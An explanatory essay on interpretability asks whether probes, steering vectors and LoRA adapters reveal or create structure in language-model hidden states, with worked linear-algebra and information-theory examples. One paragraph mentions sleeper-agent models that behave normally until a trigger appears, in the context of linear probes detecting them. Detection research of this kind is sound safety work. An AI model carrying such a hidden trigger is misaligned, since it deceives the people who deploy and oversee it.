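# Do learned probes and adapters reveal a model's existing representational structure or create it?

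## Hidden states, probes, steering vectors and adapters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes a long series of vectors. Interpretability researchers study what information these vectors carry, often by training a small component and attaching it to the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the vectors as input and does not change the model. Steering vectors and adapters change the model's internal vectors while it runs. Sometimes, after such a change, a flat boundary separates the vectors for two kinds of input that a simple classifier could barely tell apart before. Researchers disagree about whether the original model already had the distinction in some faint form or the trained component supplied it.

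### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

The usual picture of how hidden states change from layer to layer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the hidden state is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write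 the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ in two parts (leaving out a rescaling operation that matters little here):

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. At the word "it", for example, an attention block can add information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear step lets the block combine its inputs in ways that no weighted sum could.

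Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. It also becomes part of the input to every later attention and feed-forward block. A small change at layer 10 can therefore have large and complicated effects by layer 20.

### Linear probes and linear separability

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one learned weight per coordinate, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, researchers run the frozen model on labelled examples, save the hidden states, and fit w and b so that p comes out high for one class and low for the other. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use a probe of this form to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. The probe's decision flips where w·h + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three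 and a hyperplane in general. Two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, with class A consisting of the points (0,0) and (1,1) and class B of (0,1) and (1,0). No line separates the classes. For any weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the scores of the two A points add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two B points, so the A scores cannot both be negative while the B scores are both positive. The coordinates still determine the class, since a point belongs to A exactly when its coordinates are equal. Now give each point a third coordinate, 0 where the first two are equal and 1 where they differ. The plane where the third coordinate equals 1/2 separates the classes. The third coordinate adds no information, because it can be computed from the first two,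 but it must be computed before a linear classifier can use it.

Real models show the same pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes that had to tell "my" stones from "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Colour is an agree-or-differ combination of ownership and turn: a stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move. A researcher who had tried only the colour probe might have concluded that the model tracked the board poorly. A low probe score is thus weak evidence that information is absent. A high score shows that a property can be decoded from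 the hidden states but, as Barez and colleagues stress, does not show whether the model's later layers use it.

### Steering vectors and LoRA adapters

A steering vector v changes the hidden state directly. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h at a chosen layer with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The simplest recipe for v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text, average the hidden states in each set, and subtract one average from the other. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, set this recipe beside others that find the intervention by supervised training. Most steering aims at behaviour, for instance making a model refuse more or fewer requests. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts the technique to a different use. There, adding a vector at a middle layer pulls apart the hidden states of truthful and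 hallucinated statements (plausible ones that are false), which overlap heavily in the unmodified model.

An adapter changes the computation that produces the hidden states. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. Take one of the model's weight matrices W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and uses

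W + BA

in its place, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, W has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have fewer than 100,000 between them.

The rank also limits the directions in which an adapter can shift the matrix's output. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to that output. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a mixture of r fixed directions. A rank-4 adapter can therefore shift the output only within a four-dimensional subspace. The size and direction of the shift depend on x, whereas a steering vector adds the same λv for every input.

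Training starts with B at zero, so BA is also zero. The adapted model therefore starts out giving exactly the same outputs as the base model, the frozen model with nothing attached.

### AUROC, distribution shift and activation patching

Studies of probes and detectors usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Changing only the proportion of positives doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found.

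Distribution shift, which means testing on data of a different kind from the training data, often changes how well a method appears to work. Mrykhin and Malykh tried to improve linear probes by inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input while keeping its weights frozen. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With another model, Gemma 3 12B, they trained the detector on two datasets and tested it on a third. Plain probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57 and the enhanced ones between 0.52 and 0.63, and the trained vectors lowered the score on the mathematics dataset. This was a hard test because the three datasets differ widely in answer format and in the kind of error. Still, most of the advantage seems to have been specific to the detector's training data.

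Probes and AUROC measure correlations. Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is the basic causal tool. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite a chosen vector with the saved one, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, the overwritten vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the rest of the model uses. Patching detects only the effects of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are English statements about a landmark's location, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that handle English or locations in general. A trained variant, distributed alignment search, learns which direction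 within the hidden state to swap.

Patching tests the network it is run on, so if an adapter is attached, the result describes the base model and the adapter together.

### One result, two explanations

In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied language models that operate software tools, such as a flight-booking service, and sometimes fill in details the user never gave. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney, and the model books one for a date it made up. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a LoRA adapter to flag these made-up details. On unfamiliar tools, a linear probe on the frozen model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.616, while a new linear probe on the hidden states with the adapter attached reached 0.915.

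One explanation, amplification, is that the base model's hidden states already differed consistently between supplied and invented details, but the difference was small or obscured by larger, irrelevant ones. On this view, the adapter enlarged the difference until a linear probe could find it reliably. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh interpret their result this way.

Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, concluded that it potentially amplifies features that the model learned in its original training but did not emphasise. They measured how strongly a weight matrix from the middle of GPT-3 already acted along the directions that a trained rank-4 adapter used. The figure was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own strongest directions. The adapter's own size was 6.91, about 21.5 times the existing 0.32. The comparison with random directions favours some link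 to what was there before, but the factor of 21.5 means that nearly all of the adapted matrix's action along those directions comes from the adapter. The measurement also concerns only weights, so it does not show whether the hidden states carried any particular distinction.

The rival explanation is computation. On this account, the base model's hidden states represented what the user had said and what the booking contained, but not the result of comparing them. The adapter learned from labelled examples to make the comparison and added the result to the residual stream along an easily decoded direction, which the probe then detects. In the two-coordinate example, the adapter would have built the third coordinate.

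Both explanations predict the jump in AUROC, so the jump cannot distinguish between them. LoRA's design doesn't settle the question either. The adapter starts at zero, but that doesn't show how far training moved it. Low rank limits what the adapter adds at each matrix, but when the adapter is spread over many layers, the base model's attention and feed-forward blocks transform its changes between layers, and the combination can compute things that a rank-4 matrix alone could not.

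A linear probe can put a large weight on a faint direction, so amplifying that direction at the probed layer helps only to the extent that the probe had too little data, or too tight a limit on its weights, to find it unaided. For a large gain, the adapter probably has to act earlier, so that later layers process a stronger signal. The model then does some new computation whether the adapter is said to amplify a distinction or create it, and the dispute is over how much of the distinction existed beforehand.

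Barez and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for complicated, nonlinear probes. When such a probe succeeds, the hidden states may already encode the property in a tangled form, or the probe may compute the property from those states. An adapter creates the same ambiguity even when the probe on top of it is simple and linear, because the adapter may compute the property before the probe is applied.

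Whether the adapter amplifies a signal or computes it affects what the result shows about the base model. Take the claim that a model "knows" it has made up the date. If the adapter amplifies, then while filling in the form the base model already carried a signal that the date was made up. One can then ask why the signal did not stop it, and whether a better probe could recover the signal without an adapter. If the adapter computes the signal, the claim is true only of the model with the adapter attached, and citing the result as evidence about the honesty or self-knowledge of the model people use would be a mistake.

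Someone who only wants a good detector doesn't need to settle whether a probe reveals existing structure or creates it. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the text. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple linear probes could detect the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, which is useful for a safety filter even if no one understands the mechanism. The signal's origin could still affect how reliable a detector is, since one trained on a single set of labelled examples may depend on quirks of that set, but the engineer can check this directly by running the detector on new kinds of data.

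## What it means for a structure to be in the model already

Whether an adapter reveals or creates a distinction depends on what counts as the base model already having it. Researchers usually say that a model "represents" a property, such as whether the user supplied a flight date, but they use the word for claims of very different strength. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers have taken a good probe score as a sign of the quality, readability or usability of information, often without defining these terms.

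### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the hidden state carries information about X. This holds if some function, however complicated, could predict X from the hidden state better than by guessing from how common X is. Nearly every property of the prompt meets this standard. Suppose X is whether the prompt contains an even number of letters, and no two prompts share a hidden state. A large enough lookup table could then match each hidden state to its prompt and give the right answer, but few people would conclude from this that the model keeps track of letter counts.

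Linear decodability is a stricter condition than the presence of information, because it requires a linear probe to predict X well on examples outside its training set. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) constructed a case where information is present but not linearly decodable. They embedded two variables, each either +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to tell whether the two were equal. A linear probe got 50.1% right, which is chance level, while a probe that could also multiply pairs of coordinates got 100%.

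A claim about geometry describes how hidden states are arranged relative to one another. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the states for the days of the week lie on a circle, according to work reviewed by Lee and colleagues. Such an arrangement can depend on the prompt as well as on training. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a rule stated in the prompt determined whether the states for a set of concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree. An arrangement can also reflect a property other than the one the researcher is studying. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that the states for deductive, inductive and abductive problems formed three clean clusters, which a linear probe told apart perfectly at layer 32, about 80% of the way through the network, but that differences in the problems' layout explained the entire separation.

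The last claim is that the model uses X, meaning that its later computation depends on the part of the hidden state that carries X. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between using information and only carrying it with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner doesn't use it for anything to do with ink, so it does not represent the ink. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information and so behaves robustly in matters to do with the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. None of these conditions requires a flat boundary or a tidy arrangement.

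How well a linear method can decode information from a model's hidden states does not reliably indicate how much the model uses that information. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some training runs, that network produced the right answer from the hidden states about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same states was right about 20% of the time. Conversely, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found relations in Qwen3 14B that a linear method could decode but whose directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

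### The information argument

A short argument shows that the dispute cannot be about information at all. Write T for the input text, h for the base model's hidden state, and h′ for the hidden state with an adapter or steering vector in place. The mutual information between X and h is

I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(X | h) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows h. The argument has three premises.

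1. With its weights fixed, the base model computes h from the text alone, so I(X; h) ≤ I(X; T).
2. Different texts give different hidden states, so h determines the text, and I(X; T) ≤ I(X; h). The two quantities are therefore equal.
3. With the intervention's weights also fixed, the model still computes h′ from the text alone, so I(X; h′) ≤ I(X; T).

It follows that I(X; h′) ≤ I(X; h). Each inequality is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. An intervention therefore cannot create information about X. If "reveal or create" is a real question, it must be about how easily a reader can extract X or whether the model uses X.

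Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to probes on BERT, an earlier language model. They defined probing as estimating I(X; h). A probe's average log loss (its penalty for giving low probability to the right answer) cannot fall below H(X | h), so subtracting that loss from H(X) gives a lower bound on I(X; h). The best probe is therefore the most accurate one, however complex. Other researchers had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes a structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy" because there is no difference in terms of information. They also concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

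Injectivity, the property that different texts give different hidden states, was an assumption in 2020. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for the standard kind of language model, in which the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the weights. Because the model's components are smooth in a strong sense, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final hidden states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary gradient descent never moves them into it.

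Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, both above the collision threshold of one millionth. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with the hidden states rounded to 8 bits.

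Individual parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the same output for a vector and for twice that vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore describes these models as not invertible for arbitrary inputs, but invertible over the inputs they actually receive. The argument here concerns only text, so invertibility over those inputs is enough.

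Rounding is a more serious difficulty, because the theorem is about real numbers and, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out, computers store weights and hidden states at finite precision. At 16 bits per coordinate, a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates takes up 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some of those prompts must share one. This means that on a real machine, the map from prompts to a single hidden state is not injective once prompts are long enough. But the argument would fail in practice only if examples that researchers actually use, and that differ in X, shared a hidden state, and the searches found no sign of that.

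The premise about the intervention holds only if every example gets the same intervention. Using the correct label to choose each example's steering vector would supply that label from outside the model. Mutual information can also fail to reflect knowledge that training adds. Suppose X is whether a sentence gives the right birthday for some obscure person. Given the facts about the world, the sentence determines X, so the hidden state carries full information about X even if the model's training data never mentioned that person. Training an adapter on a list of correct birthdays would add knowledge in any ordinary sense, but the mutual information would not change, because it is defined for a reader who already knows how texts and labels are related.

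Apart from the rounding problem, the argument is sound, but its notion of information is too broad to be much help. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies even to an untrained network with random weights. Such a network's hidden states carry as much information about truth, grammar or invented dates as those of a finished model. A sense of "already there" that fits an untrained network equally well cannot settle what an adapter revealed. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) accepts the information argument for deterministic models but asks for separate evidence on what the hidden states represent, what computation produced that representation, and whether it guides the model's choice.

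### Usable information

Whether a hidden state contains information is a separate question from how that information can be extracted. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. Their method runs the model on candidate tokens and compares the resulting hidden states with the observed ones, a search that a linear probe cannot perform.

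Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that they had not defined ease of extraction, and their measurements show how much it matters. They trained probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages. In Turkish, BERT's hidden states left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the label, while fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left only 0.23. These cannot be the true amounts. If each hidden state is unique, it determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's states must carry at least as much information about the label. The probes, trained on a limited sample, failed to extract some of it.

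Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a measure that counts only what a restricted reader can extract. First choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(X | h) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts X from h, and H_V(X) the lowest it can reach without seeing h. The usable information, or V-information, is

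I_V(h → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | h)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing data can increase its usable information. For example, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted message has close to zero usable information until someone decrypts it.

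The four agree-or-differ points that no line could separate are a small example of this. If the four points are equally likely, the best a linear probe can do is give each class a probability of one half every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as for a probe that doesn't see the coordinates, so the linearly usable information is 0 although the mutual information is 1 bit. Adding the third coordinate, which records whether the first two differ, raises the linearly usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

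An adapter creates linearly usable information when it makes X much easier for linear probes to predict on new examples, and both sides can accept this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a newer measure of information for observers with limited computing power, and it also treats information as something that computation can create.

The disagreement remains because the definition leaves open which predictors V should include. The adapted layers and the probe on top of them form a single predictor that takes as input the hidden states just below the first adapted layer. If V includes that predictor, the base model already had the information in usable form, but if V includes only linear probes, the adapter made it usable.

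Still, V-information turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree: how rich a family of probes, and how many labelled examples, does it take to get X from the base model's hidden states? If a slightly nonlinear probe trained on a few hundred examples does as well as the adapter, the base model had already done most of the computation needed to get X. If only another deep network can match the adapter, the adapter probably did most of that computation itself. These estimates are feasible for simple families, such as linear predictors with bounded weights, for which Xu and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Richer families generally need more data, so a poor result from a complex probe may only mean that the sample was too small.

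### What survives a change of coordinates

Linear probes are the usual choice of V, and they have an advantage besides simplicity. Suppose someone replaces every hidden state h by

h* = Mh + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. This is an invertible affine map, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the space. If a probe gave the score w·h + b before the change, a probe with weights w* = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and bias b − w*·c gives every example exactly the same score afterwards. Whatever a linear probe could separate before, it can separate now, and it gains nothing new unless a limit on its weights had held it back.

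In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for classes that are only partly separable. They consider flat boundaries that have every example of one class on the same side, and count the fewest examples of the other class that must also fall on that side. Affine maps that do not merge points leave this count unchanged, whereas the nonlinear functions inside a network can improve the separation or undo it. Adding the same steering vector to every hidden state is an affine map of this kind, so it cannot change linear separability at the layer where it is added. Any gain has to come from the nonlinear layers that follow.

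Geometry is much less stable under rescaling. For example, two classes might have averages 1 apart along the first coordinate, with every point within 0.4 of its class average in that coordinate, while the second coordinate ranges from −100 to 100 and is unrelated to class. A plot of these points shows one long streak. Dividing the second coordinate by 1,000 produces a plot with two compact clusters. The same boundary, halfway between the averages, separates the classes perfectly in both plots.

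An invertible affine map preserves midpoints, keeps parallel lines parallel and keeps points on a common plane, but it can change distances, angles, cosine similarities, the tightness of clusters and the directions of greatest variance. If an adapter pulls two clusters apart, a change of units could therefore have produced the same separation, unless a linear probe also does better on new examples.

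Whether two concepts lie at right angles depends on how you measure angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses Park and colleagues' "causal inner product", which redefines angles so that concepts that can vary independently are roughly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues caution that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling the space to equalise its variance in all directions can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent.

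Lee and Kondor turn the invariance of linear probes into a rule for choosing nonlinear ones. If two models produce identical output scores on every input, an invertible affine map must connect their final hidden states, provided that each model's final hidden states span the whole space and its output matrix has full rank. Lee and Kondor hold that a family of probes should give the same verdicts in either model's coordinate system. They also want probes to be shallow, meaning that the family forms a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that the only families that satisfy both requirements, apart from the one containing just the zero probe, consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

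On real text, a degree-2 probe can detect a distinction better than a linear one. Whether a subject and verb agree in number depends on the product of two features, one for each word. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on each word and combined their scores. On three small Pythia models, a linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, and a combination built around a single product reached 0.901 to 0.955. Allowing all products at once reached only 0.819 to 0.872, because it overfitted the training data. If an adapter seems to compute a distinction itself, a degree-2 probe on the base model is therefore a natural test to run before concluding that the distinction was absent.

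The theorem gives less guidance than it seems to, partly because it rests on a symmetry that Lee and Kondor prove only for the final layer. Steering vectors and adapters often act in the middle of the network, where Lee and Kondor expect symmetries to be weaker or only approximate. The theorem's guidance also depends heavily on how "shallow" is defined. A neural network with ten hidden units, for example, still has ten after an affine change, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes such networks only because the sum of two of them may need twenty units, so anyone who considers ten hidden units shallow enough can keep using them.

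### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in their hidden states. If models encoded every feature they use this way, linear probes would be the right tool for detecting features, and if a well-trained linear probe failed to detect a feature in the base model, that would be good evidence that the model lacked it. Lee and colleagues distinguish several versions of the hypothesis and trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

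The strong version, that all features are directions, faces counterexamples such as the circle of weekdays. The circle also shows why geometry and decodability need separate names. A linear probe can pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest. But no single direction orders the days from Monday to Sunday, and no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

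The weak version is only that some features are directions. Many examples support it, but it is hard to see what could refute it, and success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset.

Park and colleagues proposed a causal version with three parts. The differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. With a suitable inner product, the three parts are aspects of one structure. This proof, too, covers only the last layer, so it cannot be used to infer that a middle layer has a linearly decodable feature because a steering vector works there.

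Saurez and colleagues argue that the architecture pushes features towards linear form. A model's output layer is linear, and so is the step in which attention copies content from one position to another. Any feature that such a step reads has to occupy the same subspace in every context. Their division experiment fits this account. With a nonlinear output network, some training runs arranged the numbers in a circular pattern that a linear probe could read, while others produced a solution that it could not read. The argument's scope is limited because its definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear readout can recover it. The feed-forward blocks in every layer are nonlinear and can use combinations of coordinates that no linear probe would find.

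The poor linear probe score that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found on the frozen model therefore leaves two possibilities. The base model might compare the request with the booking but encode the result in a form that only its later layers can use, or it might never compare them.

### Separability in high dimensions

Even for someone who has settled on linear readers, perfect separation of a training set proves very little. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling N points with two classes a hyperplane can reproduce. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, gives the formula for hyperplanes through the origin. For a probe with a bias term in d dimensions, the number of separable labellings becomes

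2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. When the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the agree-or-differ labelling and its reverse.

A linear probe in d dimensions has d weights and a bias, and these d + 1 adjustable numbers are enough to give each of d + 1 points in general position any score. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore reproduce every labelling of up to 4,097 such points, including labels assigned by coin toss. For a larger number of points N, the share of labellings it can reproduce equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. That share is about 98% at 8,000 points, exactly half at 8,194, and about 1% at 8,400.

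Real hidden states may lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions, in which case that smaller number limits how many arbitrarily labeled examples a linear probe can separate. Separable training sets are still common. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found the training set linearly separable in 152 of the 168 cases. Those datasets had meaningful labels, so high dimension may not be the whole explanation, but wherever there were few enough examples, random labels would have been separable too.

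This also limits the claim that an intervention makes two classes separable. With 2,000 labelled examples in general position and 4,096 coordinates, the classes are already linearly separable in the base model, whatever the labels are, so the intervention cannot be what makes the training examples separable. A claim of improvement has to rest on examples that the probe did not train on. Even there, *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that linear probes can score well on control tasks, which are versions of a task with random labels. A two-dimensional plot that shows the classes separated is even weaker evidence, since they may already have been separable in the other 4,094 dimensions before the intervention. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did test their probes on unfamiliar tools, so their improvement reflects more than a good fit to the training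 examples.

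## How adding one fixed vector can make two classes separable

Adding the same steering vector to every hidden state cannot make two classes easier to separate at that layer. But the right vector can make them separable at a later layer, because the frozen layers in between can transform the shifted states differently from the originals.

### Why the shift does nothing by itself

Adding the same vector c = λv to every state h is an invertible affine map. A linear probe w·h + b gives the same scores on the shifted states if its bias changes to b − w·c, and changing the bias back reverses this. The best possible linear probe therefore has the same accuracy and AUROC before and after the shift.

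Adding the same vector c to every state also leaves the difference between any two states at that layer unchanged, since (h + c) − (h′ + c) = h − h′. Researchers often describe steering vectors as amplifying features, but any amplification of differences between inputs must happen in later layers.

Those layers must be nonlinear. If they computed an affine function F(h) = Mh + d, then F(h + c) would equal F(h) + Mc, which is just another fixed shift. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) makes the same point about image classifiers. In a linear model, a fixed addition to the input can push every answer towards one class but cannot change how the model processes the rest of the input.

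A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step on which a fixed vector can act. Normalisation divides a state by its length, and the shift changes that length by different amounts for different inputs. Feed-forward units have thresholds, and a shift can carry a unit across its threshold for some inputs but not for others. Attention is less obvious. Leaving out normalisation and position information, the score that position i gives to position j is q_i·k_j, where q_i = W_q h_i is the query, k_j = W_k h_j is the key, and W_q and W_k are frozen matrices. Shifting every state by c turns the score into

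q_i·k_j + q_i·(W_k c) + (W_q c)·k_j + constant

The second term is the same for every j, so it cancels when the model converts the scores into proportions. The third term remains and, whatever the input, draws attention towards tokens whose keys point along W_q c. A fixed vector can therefore change which tokens' information reaches the end of the text.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of shifts on artificial data by counting the points of class B that must fall on the same side as all of class A. This count initially equalled 40% of class A. It fell to an average of 2.5% after they subtracted 0.5 from every coordinate, multiplied by 1.5 and applied GELU or SiLU, two smooth relatives of the function that sets negatives to zero.

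Adding a fixed vector at one layer of a language model can also change its output. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran models on the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". They then added a vector, the same one for every input, to a hidden state from the first run. This moved the output towards what the model produced under the second instruction, but it did not give the hidden states at that layer the arrangement they had under that instruction. The simplest kind of map that came close to doing so was a full affine map, which mixes coordinates.

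### The vector, the frozen layers and the classifier form one probe

Let F stand for all the frozen layers above the point where the vector enters. With a linear classifier on top, the final score is

w·F(h + λv) + b

where h now covers the states at all token positions. Considered as a function of the unmodified h, this is a nonlinear probe. Its trainable parts are v, w and b, and its fixed part is a stack of the model's own layers. Setting v to zero gives back an ordinary linear probe on the final layer.

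A before-and-after test therefore compares two probes of the same base model, the second drawn from a larger family than the first. The best probe in the larger family will fit the training data at least as well as the best probe in the smaller one, whether or not the base model represented the distinction.

This probe is unusual because nearly all of its computation uses the base model's weights. One can argue that the vector reveals existing structure because those weights were already there, or that it creates structure because the base model runs them on h and never on h + λv.

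### A worked example with four states

Suppose the hidden states are (x₁, x₂), where each coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label is whether the two signs agree. A frozen block keeps both coordinates and adds a third,

r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never below −2, so the quantity inside the brackets is always at least 1 and the ReLU never changes anything. On these inputs r is simply x₁ + x₂ + 3, an affine function, so the classes stay inseparable, as in the earlier agree-or-differ example.

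Now add v = (−1.5, −1.5) to every state before the block. The shifted coordinates are y₁ = x₁ − 1.5 and y₂ = x₂ − 1.5, and the third coordinate becomes ReLU(y₁ + y₂ + 3) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). A linear classifier with the score 2r − (y₁ + y₂) then separates the classes:

| Original state | Signs | r without v | Shifted state | r with v | Score with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | agree | 5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 5 |
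| (1, −1) | differ | 3 | (−0.5, −2.5) | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | differ | 3 | (−2.5, −0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | agree | 1 | (−2.5, −2.5) | 0 | 5 |

Any threshold between 3 and 5 gives perfect accuracy. The vector moved the ReLU's bend into the middle of the data, so the unit now responds only when both signs are positive. No part of the unsteered block computed this or any other nonlinear function on these four inputs.

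Whether a vector can help also depends on the frozen weights. If the unit had computed ReLU(x₁ + 3), no vector would have helped, because x₁ takes only two values and any function of it is affine on those values. The vector must also have the right direction and size. A shift along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so it has no effect. A shift of (−a, −a) works only for a between 0.5 and 2.5, because outside that range the unit is on for every input or off for every input.

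The four output points are also affinely independent, like the corners of a tetrahedron, which makes this success weaker evidence about the base model. Subtracting the last output point, (−2.5, −2.5, 0), from the other three gives (2, 2, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The matrix with these rows has determinant 8, which is nonzero, so the four points do not lie in one plane. An affine function can therefore give them any four scores, and all 16 ways of labelling the points are separable, including labels assigned at random. Without the vector, Cover's count gives 14. The same v works for every labelling, and only the classifier's weights change.

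Good performance on new examples would rule out memorisation, but it wouldn't show that the base model had computed the rule. If real inputs were scattered slightly around the four corners, the classifier would handle new inputs correctly for any of the 16 rules.

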